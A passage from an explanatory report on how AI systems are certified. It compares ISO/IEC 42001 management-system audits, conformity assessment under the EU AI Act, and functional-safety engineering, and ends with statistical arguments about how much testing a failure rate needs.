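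Surveillance each year should take about a third of the time spent on the initial audit, and recertification at least two thirds. Where the client's AI systems are high-risk or serve a sensitive purpose, the certifier must also agree with the client on indicators that show when those systems have changed. If an indicator changes, the certifier considers extra checks. This is ISO/IEC 42006's best answer to the objection that annual visits are too infrequent for a product that changes weekly, but how well it works depends on which indicators they choose.

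#### Impartiality and wording

Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, whatever those audits are called. They can teach public courses if the material is generic. They may not outsource the certification work, and they must have insurance or an equivalent in proportion to their clients' turnover.

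A client can tell the certifier before the audit that it won't share certain material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit properly without that material. If it can't, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. A certifier may therefore certify a client without seeing any of its code.

Every certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The general rules already forbid clients from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging.

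### Accreditation in practice

Accreditation bodies have made these rules requirements for accreditation. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists ISO/IEC 42006 alongside ISO/IEC 42001 and ANAB's own Accreditation Rule 59. NABCB's checklist has a row for each clause, where the certifier names the document that addresses the requirement and NABCB's assessors record whether the certifier complies and add comments.

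The number of accredited certifiers is small but growing. UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited its first, BSI, in November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). BSI added ANAB's accreditation in March 2026 and had also obtained one from the Dutch accreditation body (BSI, 2026). *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had only four accredited certifiers for the standard in September 2026.

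### Who holds certificates

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024, eight months before ISO published the rules for certifiers. The certificate covers four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for companies; and the text-extraction and transcription services Textract and Transcribe. A customer who uses another AWS service has to check whether the certificate covers it. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings.

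Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for parts of their AI operations, according to the think tank CEPA. The trade site AI CERTs also names Anthropic and the security company Darktrace. The online glossary Explore Agentic lists ten public holders as of April 2026, including IBM for its Granite models.

Totals are harder to establish, since the ISO survey did not cover ISO/IEC 42001 until its 2025 edition. According to Explore Agentic, the consultancy BCG announced in January 2026 that it was among the first hundred organisations certified worldwide, but such claims are difficult to check. The public register, CertSearch, has gaps because Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certifiers to use it. DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* also warns them that uploading certificate data may be inadmissible under accreditation law.

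### The ranking tool under audit

Suppose the software company applies for a certificate for "the design, development and support of applicant-ranking software". It is an AI producer with 40 people working on the tool across its life cycle, so the calculation starts at 8.5 auditor-days. The company sells under two regulatory frameworks, which adds one day. The certifier classes the tool as high-risk, which adds another day. Two extra controls add 0.2 days. The total is 10.7 auditor-days, followed by about 3.5 days of surveillance a year.

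In stage one, the auditor reads the AI policy, the risk criteria, the impact assessment and the statement of applicability. One criterion is that "two equally qualified applicants should not be more than 20 places apart in a list of 200". The impact assessment covers applicants with foreign qualifications and applicants with career gaps. The auditor also asks how the company decides which changes to the model are significant.

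In stage two she picks three of the year's fifty releases and follows each through the records. For the first two she finds a change request, a new risk assessment, test results within the 20-place limit and a manager's approval. For the third, the company retrained the model on new data and shipped it without reassessing the risks, although its own procedure counts retraining as significant. She records a nonconformity. The company finds that the engineer on duty didn't know the procedure, changes the release software so that nobody can skip the step, and checks its other releases for the same fault.

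She also reads complaints from applicants, the contract with the supplier of the training data, the internal audit report and the minutes of the management review, but she does not have to run any applications through the tool.

The certificate then confirms that the company's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, within the stated scope and under a given version of the statement of applicability. It does not include an error rate, a comparison with rival tools or the 20-place limit. An employer who wants this information has to ask for the test results.

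### The missing safety level

Critics of this approach object that a company can earn the certificate without reaching any measured level of safety. The text supports this objection, because the company sets its own risk criteria and chooses its own controls. The control on verification and validation calls for defined measures and criteria but sets no pass mark. A competitor that allowed equally qualified applicants to be ranked up to 60 places apart could receive a certificate with the same wording, provided it documented, tested and met that limit.

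The auditor has some power here, because certifiers must ensure that a client's risk assessment adequately reflects its activities and that the client has identified the controls it needs. A company that had never considered discrimination against applicants would struggle to pass, since the impact assessment has to cover individuals. But an auditor who thinks 60 places is too many has little to cite, because she must tie every nonconformity to a specific requirement.

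Defenders can reply that this is deliberate. A limit that suits a graduate scheme may be absurd for surgeons, and a committee that wrote one into an international standard would need years to change it. They can also say that the certificate carries a disclaimer against using it as a product label. The second reply is fair to the standard but doesn't fully address how buyers use it. AI CERTs reports that cloud customers now ask for proof of compliance when they take on a supplier, and a customer who asks for nothing else learns only how the supplier manages its work.

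A better reply is that the certificate can be part of a larger assessment. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice. The product certifier could then concentrate on the ranking tool itself.

ISO/IEC 42007 will offer a framework for designing and running conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. SC 42 is developing it with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The draft was open for public comment until 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), and DAkkS expects publication in late 2027. Since the document is guidance for people who design schemes, a limit for ranking tools would still have to come from a particular scheme, a contract or a law.

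In the EU, a certificate for the organisation won't replace an assessment of the product. ISO/IEC 42001 is becoming a European standard, as iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* entry shows, but the European Commission has found that it does not serve the AI Act. A different standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management that the Act requires.

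## The case for certifying the product against the law

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company seeking certification decides how much risk is acceptable. In the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), EU legislators instead chose the interests that an AI product must respect, wrote requirements to protect them, and banned the sale of certain AI systems unless they meet those requirements.

The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and medical devices this way. The law sets essential requirements, which describe the result a product must achieve, and standards supply the technical detail. Once an assessment shows that the product meets the requirements, the manufacturer adds the CE marking and can sell the product in every member state. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every provider would have to devise its own way to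 prove compliance, and assessors could hardly compare cases.

Supporters of this approach can point to its democratic basis, since elected politicians agreed the AI Act's requirements, while an unelected manager approves a company's risk criteria. The approach is also fairly flexible, because a committee can revise a standard without reopening the law. It also creates a single market. According to TechRound, the European Commission argues that uneven national rules and legal uncertainty had slowed the uptake of AI across the EU.

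### What the Act requires

The Act's main product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its intended use. Those uses fall in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The tool that ranks job applicants falls under employment. Annex III systems that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt, but not if they profile people, as the ranking tool does.

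Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text with the latest changes marked. For the ranking tool, the main requirements would work as follows:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The company identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and reduces them. It tests the tool against metrics and thresholds that it has set beforehand.
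- **Data (Article 10).** The company uses training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examines them for bias.
- **Documentation (Article 11).** It writes a technical file that lets an authority judge whether the tool complies, and keeps it up to date.
- **Logs (Article 12).** The tool automatically records events while it operates.
- **Instructions (Article 13).** The recruiter gets instructions that explain what the tool can and can't do.
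- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The recruiter can understand the ranking, override it and stop the tool.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The tool reaches an "appropriate" level of each, and the instructions state its accuracy.
- **Quality management (Article 17).** The company has written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and several other matters.

Including fundamental rights makes a large difference to the applicant. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a woman who misses out on a job because the tool wrongly ranked her last has suffered no harm. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging, defines harm to include "interference with fundamental rights". According to a note, the interference can be economic, and the person need not be aware of it. If the tool ranked her last because of her ethnic origin, she has suffered harm under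 this definition even if she never finds out.

The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate, however. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards can't set one either, because the tolerable rate depends on the use. They propose general standards for the methods and a separate profile for each sector that sets the thresholds. The main European projects under way in July 2026 did not include a profile for recruitment.

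The software company would therefore still choose its own limit for how far apart two equally qualified applicants may rank. But Article 9 requires thresholds appropriate to the tool's purpose. An authority that considers a gap of 60 places too large can cite that article and order the company to correct or withdraw the tool. An auditor working under ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable power.

### How a standard gains legal effect

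The process starts with a request from the European Commission, which for the AI Act asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. Commission staff observe the drafting committee's meetings but don't draft the text. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect.

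Article 40 gives a provider that follows a cited standard a presumption of conformity. In the Commission's words, this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to the public authorities, which must show that the system doesn't conform. The European Commission's *OJEU citation EC checklist* limits the presumption to legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the law. A provider that doesn't follow the standards can prove conformity in its own way, but it must persuade the authorities that its method is good enough.

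Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. Common specifications also give a presumption of conformity, but they are less voluntary than standards because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

#### EN 18286, the first cited standard

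The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

EN 18286 supports Article 17. The Commission asked for it because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 differ from the Act's. A provider that follows EN 18286 can show that it has the right procedures, but gains no presumption that its product meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The standard covers only one article, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything".

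Even for Article 17, there is some legal doubt about whether EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity. Article 40 links the presumption to the requirements for high-risk systems, but Article 17 is an obligation on their providers. The European Commission's request for the standards also described the presumption as one of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. However, a 2026 amendment to the Act mentions a presumption for both the requirements and the obligations, so authorities will probably accept EN 18286 as evidence of compliance with Article 17.

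#### The standards still in draft

The other standards are late. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, lists the main projects as of July 2026. Three drafts had reached public enquiry, the stage when national standards bodies collect comments: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the logging draft, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity.

| Subject | Document | Related article | Status in mid-2026 |
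|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development |
| Trustworthiness: logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| Trustworthiness: transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development |
| Trustworthiness: human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development |
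| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Enquiry began on 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development |

CEN and CENELEC had hoped to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. In October 2025 they adopted measures to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at the enquiry could skip the formal vote. If a draft skipped the vote, the committee would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. The committee's working methods have also drawn criticism, and in November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's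 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At that pace, it would cite the logging standard in early September 2027, only three months before the requirements begin to apply to Annex III systems.

### The two assessment procedures

Article 43 provides two procedures for the systems in Annex III. Under one of them, internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own system. It checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical file shows compliance with the product requirements, and that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the file. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and, for most systems, registers the product in an EU database. Under the definitions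 in ISO/IEC 17000, the result is a declaration rather than a certification.

Under the other procedure, in Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical file. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, the notified body must run its own. It can also examine the trained model after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking. An ISO/IEC 42001 client, by contrast, can ask its certifier to do the audit without seeing its data and source code.

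If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product covered by Annex I. The body audits the quality management system periodically and must approve changes that could affect compliance. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

The table shows who assesses each type of high-risk system.

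| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems in the seven areas other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Biometric systems under the notified-body procedure, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The market surveillance authority, which acts as the notified body |
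| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |
| Products under Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | The product's own law governs the assessment, and most of the AI Act does not apply directly |

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer of a toy with a high-risk AI component can still do this, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's product requirements. The Commission has cited none for Articles 9 to 15, so such manufacturers can't yet use this option. If a system is a product under Section A and is also listed in Annex III, the provider follows the product law's procedure.

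### How a notified body gets its authority

A notified body gets its authority from a member state. Each state appoints at least one notifying authority, which assesses applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. The state can leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. The notifying authority may not sell conformity assessments or consultancy.

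Under Article 31, an applicant must show that it is independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors must not have helped to design, sell or use the systems they assess, and it must not offer consultancy that could compromise its independence. It needs liability insurance and permanent access to staff who understand the relevant AI systems and data. It can subcontract some of the work with the provider's agreement, but must know enough to judge the subcontractor's results.

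If the applicant qualifies, the notifying authority tells the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it has submitted other evidence of its competence. If nobody objects, the applicant can start work.

The national authority must investigate if it has reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can also investigate a body whose competence is in doubt and ask the member state to act. If the state refuses, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself. After a withdrawal, some of the body's certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it.

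Article 35 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the bodies designated under the Act. The list is probably still empty. After the May 2026 political agreement on the amendments, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that designation could not start until the EU and the member states had adopted further measures. It thought this might happen in early 2027 if legislators acted quickly. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies.

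### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators said they adopted it mainly because the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements.

The regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Those in Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model, so a provider can keep selling an old design without a conformity assessment. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even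 if the design has not changed.

The omnibus also made it easier for existing notified bodies to assess AI. A body can submit a single application under the AI Act and a product law, where that law provides for it, and needs only one AI Act designation for all the product laws it works under. Until it has that designation, a notified body for medical devices, for example, can assess the AI in those devices if its existing designation already covered certain parts of Article 31, including independence and competence. It must apply for the AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

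The omnibus is unclear about what happens after that. Its introduction describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so the power would end about six months before the requirements for products apply, but the amended Article 43 contains only the deadline for applying. A body that applied on time but is still waiting for a decision in August 2028 may therefore not know whether it can issue certificates.

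The temporary power applies to biometric systems only if a product law also covers them. Otherwise, their providers need a body designated under the AI Act itself.

Designation is also becoming more specific. A new annex lists codes for the kinds of AI a body may assess: 11 for the product laws, three for biometric systems and eight for types of technology. One technology code covers emerging AI, including AI agents. A body might therefore be allowed to assess face recognition but not an agent that acts on the matches.

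The Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model built by the same company or group of companies. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office must arrange one, and a notified body carries it out on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly.

Other changes narrow the requirements. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moved to Section B of Annex I, so the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Smaller companies can complete the technical file on a simplified form that notified bodies must accept.

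### The ranking tool under the Act

Suppose the software company launches a new ranking tool in January 2028. The tool is for recruitment, so the company uses internal control.

Its engineers list the risks, including that the tool might rank applicants with foreign qualifications unfairly. They keep the limit of 20 places between equally qualified applicants and test the tool on old applications. They find that the training data contain few people with career gaps, so they add more and repeat the tests. The technical file records all of this. A manager compares the file with the Act's requirements, checks the quality management system and signs the declaration. The company then registers the tool and starts selling it with the CE marking.

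No outsider has examined the tool or the company's records, though a recruiter who sees the CE marking might reasonably assume that one has. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor would at least have spent 10.7 days on the company.

The company has to monitor the tool after the sale and report serious incidents. If it makes a substantial modification, it has to repeat the assessment. A change is substantial if the initial assessment didn't plan for it and it affects the tool's compliance, or if it alters the tool's intended purpose. If the company describes in the technical file how it will retrain the model and within what limits, retraining within that plan won't require a new assessment. Retraining on a new kind of data that the file doesn't mention may require one.

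If the company had launched the tool in November 2027 instead, it could have kept selling the same design without any assessment. But it releases a new version every week, and the exemption would end with the first significant design change.

### A face-recognition system under the Act

Suppose another company sells a system that compares faces at a football stadium's gates with a list of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, because it identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Data-protection law separately determines whether the stadium may process these images at all.

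As standards stand, the company would need a notified body to launch the system, because the Commission has not cited any standards for Articles 9 to 15. If the Commission still hasn't cited any on 2 December 2027 and no body is designated for biometrics, the company won't be able to launch a new system legally.

Once it finds a notified body, the assessment might go as follows:

1. The company submits its technical file and the documents on its quality management system. If it follows EN 18286, the notified body can check those documents against a cited standard.
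2. The assessors examine the training images and find few older women among them. They ask for error rates by age and sex, don't trust the company's figures, and run their own test.
3. They check the logs. Article 12 requires a record of when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the images that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The logging draft has a section on these records. It also requires the company to keep logs for longer if the harm is irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and its cause.
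4. They check that the stadium can follow the rule in Article 14 that at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A steward at the gate could not turn a supporter away on the strength of one alert.
5. They try to fool the system with altered images. The cybersecurity draft requires tests of this kind. It also lets a provider replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if it justifies this in the technical file.
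6. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate for up to four years. Its identification number appears next to the CE marking.

If the police were the customer, the company could not choose its assessor. The market surveillance authority, which for police systems is often the data-protection authority, would act as the notified body. The Act also bans the police from using real-time face recognition in public places, with a few exceptions.

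Once the Commission has cited standards for all the product requirements, a company that follows them in full can assess its own face-recognition system without a notified body. Progress on the standards could therefore reduce the number of independent assessments in the only Annex III area that now requires them.

### The objection about self-assessment

Critics object that the Act relies mostly on providers to assess their own systems. Seven of the eight areas in Annex III never require a notified body, and they include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. A company under pressure to launch has a reason to interpret "appropriate" accuracy generously, and it may be able to do so without being dishonest because the Act sets no pass mark.

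Defenders of the Act can reply that self-assessment doesn't reduce the provider's legal responsibility. TechRound quotes the Commission as saying that providers "remain responsible for the safety and compliance of the system throughout its lifecycle". Market surveillance authorities also have more power than a private certifier, which can do little more than withdraw its certificate. They can demand the technical file, the training data and, in some cases, the source code, and they can order a company to withdraw its system. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

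They can also point out that the value of an independent assessment depends on the assessor's competence. Legislators explained in the Act's introduction that they had limited third-party assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience of product safety, but AI outside products involved different risks. Requiring a notified body to assess every recruitment tool now would stop new tools from reaching the market without making any of them safer.

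This is a good argument for starting with self-assessment, but the reply about enforcement is weaker. An authority usually acts after a complaint or an incident, and an applicant whom the tool ranks unfairly seldom knows enough to complain. Enforcement also depends on national authorities, and the legislators acknowledge in the omnibus that there were delays in setting these up. Until those authorities regularly inspect self-assessed systems, the CE marking on a ranking tool mainly shows an employer that the provider has accepted legal responsibility for it.

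The Commission can extend third-party assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. Under Article 43, it must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

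## The case for certifying on engineering evidence, and what testing can show

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the provider to decide what that is. Safety engineers would set a numerical limit, before anyone builds a protective system, on how often it may fail when a person's safety depends on it. In their view, a certificate should mean that somebody has shown dangerous failures to be rarer than that limit in the intended use, because a manufacturer can keep a good quality manual and still produce a machine that injures workers.

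Engineering standards deal mainly with injury, so most of this section uses the example of a robot arm that packs parcels beside human workers, rather than the tool that ranks job applicants. A camera monitors the area around the arm, and software that has learned from examples to recognise people (a neural network) stops the arm when somebody reaches in.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working when needed. Several industries have their own versions, including ISO 26262 for cars. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 estimate how often and how badly the arm would hurt someone without the camera. They compare the result with the tolerable risk, and the size of the gap determines the safety integrity level (SIL) of the stopping function. The right-hand column below shows how long the function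 would have to run without a dangerous failure for testing alone to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets each hourly limit on such failures.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million hours |
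| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million hours |

Workers reach towards the arm many times a day, so the hourly limits apply. If the stopping function needs SIL 3, it must average less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

For a relay, engineers can calculate such a rate from records of how relays wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and a new program has no failure records. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that IEC 61508, oddly, sets a maximum failure rate for the safety function but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that rate. Instead, the standard recommends development methods, with stricter ones for higher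 safety integrity levels. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had demonstrated the rate to an assessor's satisfaction, though they thought such demonstrations should be routine.

A SIL 3 certificate for software therefore depends largely on how the developers worked, so the case for it is closer to the case for certifying the organisation than engineers tend to admit. It is still more demanding than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the standard specifies the methods and the hazard determines the required level. Certification bodies such as TÜV SÜD and exida issue SIL certificates under schemes they wrote themselves.

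### Extending the standards to AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and some functional-safety standards forbid AI in protective systems outright. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the main attempt to find a place for it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the text unaltered. It grades AI by its role, in four usage levels, which in the warehouse might look like this:

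- Level A: the neural network is part of the protective system. It either decides when to stop the arm (A1) or only runs diagnostic checks (A2).
- Level B: engineers use AI to develop the protective system, but no AI runs in it.
- Level C: AI plans the arm's movements. A bad plan makes the protective system step in more often, but the AI is not part of that system.
- Level D: AI reads the parcel labels on a separate computer and can't affect the protective system at all.

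TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing standards. They can do the same for Class II if they supplement those standards with additional methods, such as further testing. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep-learning models usually belong in Class II or III, although the ordinary code libraries beneath them can be Class I. If the network that stops the arm is in Class III, TR 5469 offers no way to justify using it at level A. Levels A to C apply only to models that stop learning before release.

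The boundary between Class II and Class III matters most for AI. It depends on whether the assessor believes the additional methods are good enough, so two competent assessors could classify the same network differently.

TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so nobody can certify against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice for Part 1, engineers are meant to use them together with existing functional-safety standards, so the certifiers who now work with IEC 61508 are the likely assessors. The project is still in draft. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives worked examples, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

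IEC 61508 is close to a third edition. Voting on the new Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page expects publication in early 2027. According to BSI's draft notice of the same title, the new edition covers Class I AI software, and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. It doesn't cover Class III software, but the hardware that runs such software can still have an integrity level. A buyer who sees "SIL 3" on a computer sold for running neural networks could easily assume that the level applies to the network.

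#### Cars

Carmakers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that can't detect a pedestrian in low sun.

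Its drafters concluded that they could not give detailed requirements for the development process or the product, because the uses of AI in cars vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Each project team has to make its own argument that its AI is safe enough, and keep re-evaluating that argument while the cars are on the road.

In August 2025 the certification body SGS-TÜV Saar issued the first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800 to the Chinese carmaker Geely, according to *First global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification awarded to Geely* (Awan, 2025). The certificate covers Geely's safety process but doesn't give a failure rate for the AI in any particular car. ISO is now turning the specification into a full standard. It registered the part on general requirements, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, as a new project on 7 October 2026.

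### Safety cases

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the robot arm, the main claim might be that the arm will strike a worker less than once in ten million hours. That claim depends on several smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Test results support the claim that the network notices a person in time, brake measurements support the claim that the arm stops within half a second of the signal, and a floor plan supports the claim that nobody can approach from behind the camera. An assessor can then look for weaknesses in the evidence, such as a floor plan that may predate a new door.

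UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. It consists largely of criteria for judging safety cases. The current edition, the third, added lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). According to UL, the safety case must cover the first version of the vehicle and every software update, and must draw on analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and safe testing on public roads. The standard requires some specific records, such as a log of hazards, but leaves the design process to the developer. Assessors mainly check whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed, according to the standard's introduction.

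A safety case is better than a test score alone because the developer must write down why the score matters. But the developer writes that argument, and an assessor who checks that it is complete and well structured may not notice that it rests on a poor measurement.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that the assessor must be independent but need not come from outside the company. Philip Koopman, an engineer who contributed much of the standard's content, still encourages companies to use an outside body, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A company that conforms gets no special certificate and may not announce the result.

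### How much testing a failure rate needs

If arguments and development methods are only indirect evidence, the obvious alternative is to run the system and count its failures. Suppose the network must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who reach towards the arm. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

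0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Ladkin and Littlewood round this to 3,000 and give 4,600 for 99% confidence. A network that fails once needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim at 95% confidence, and one that fails twice needs about 6,300.

An ordinary laboratory could do this much testing. An employer could ask the maker of the ranking tool to draw 2,995 pairs of equally qualified applicants at random from real vacancies and show that the tool ranked no pair more than 20 places apart. Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor the CE marking requires such a test.

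The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. If the true rate is one failure per ten million hours, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−T/10,000,000). This falls to 5% at about 30 million hours, which would take one robot arm running day and night about 3,400 years, and a thousand arms about three and a half. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing (2020)* explains that most established ways of gaining assurance cannot be used with machine learning, so evidence from operation matters more. For the most demanding requirements, however, nobody can collect enough of it.

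"95% confidence" is also easy to misread. Ladkin and Littlewood explain it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the limit. Strictly, it means a system that doesn't meet the limit would pass the test at most 1 time in 20. Imagine that 1,000 networks take the 2,995-trial test. A hundred never fail, and the other 900 fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 trials. All the good ones pass, and so do about 45 of the others, so nearly a third of the 145 certificates are wrong. The share of wrong certificates depends on the quality of the products companies submit.

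#### Counting what the assessor already knows

Engineers can shorten the test if they have good reasons to trust the system beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for doing this cautiously. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that a simple, thoroughly checked program will never fail. The method then makes the worst assumption consistent with that statement. Here, it puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate just above the limit. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the program meets the 1-in-1,000 limit is at least:

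0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 750 trials, a quarter of the original number. For a limit of one failure in ten million hours, reaching 95% would still take about 7.5 million hours, or 850 years for a single unit running continuously.

The starting figure of 90% is hard to justify for a neural network, because nobody can check its logic by reading it. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, because even favourable results will eventually lower it. They also found that, in some scenarios, a system that never failed earned less confidence than one that failed a few times. A plausible reason is that a long run without failures can be a sign that the tests were correlated, and correlated tests provide less evidence than the same number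 of independent tests.

### When the sums stop applying

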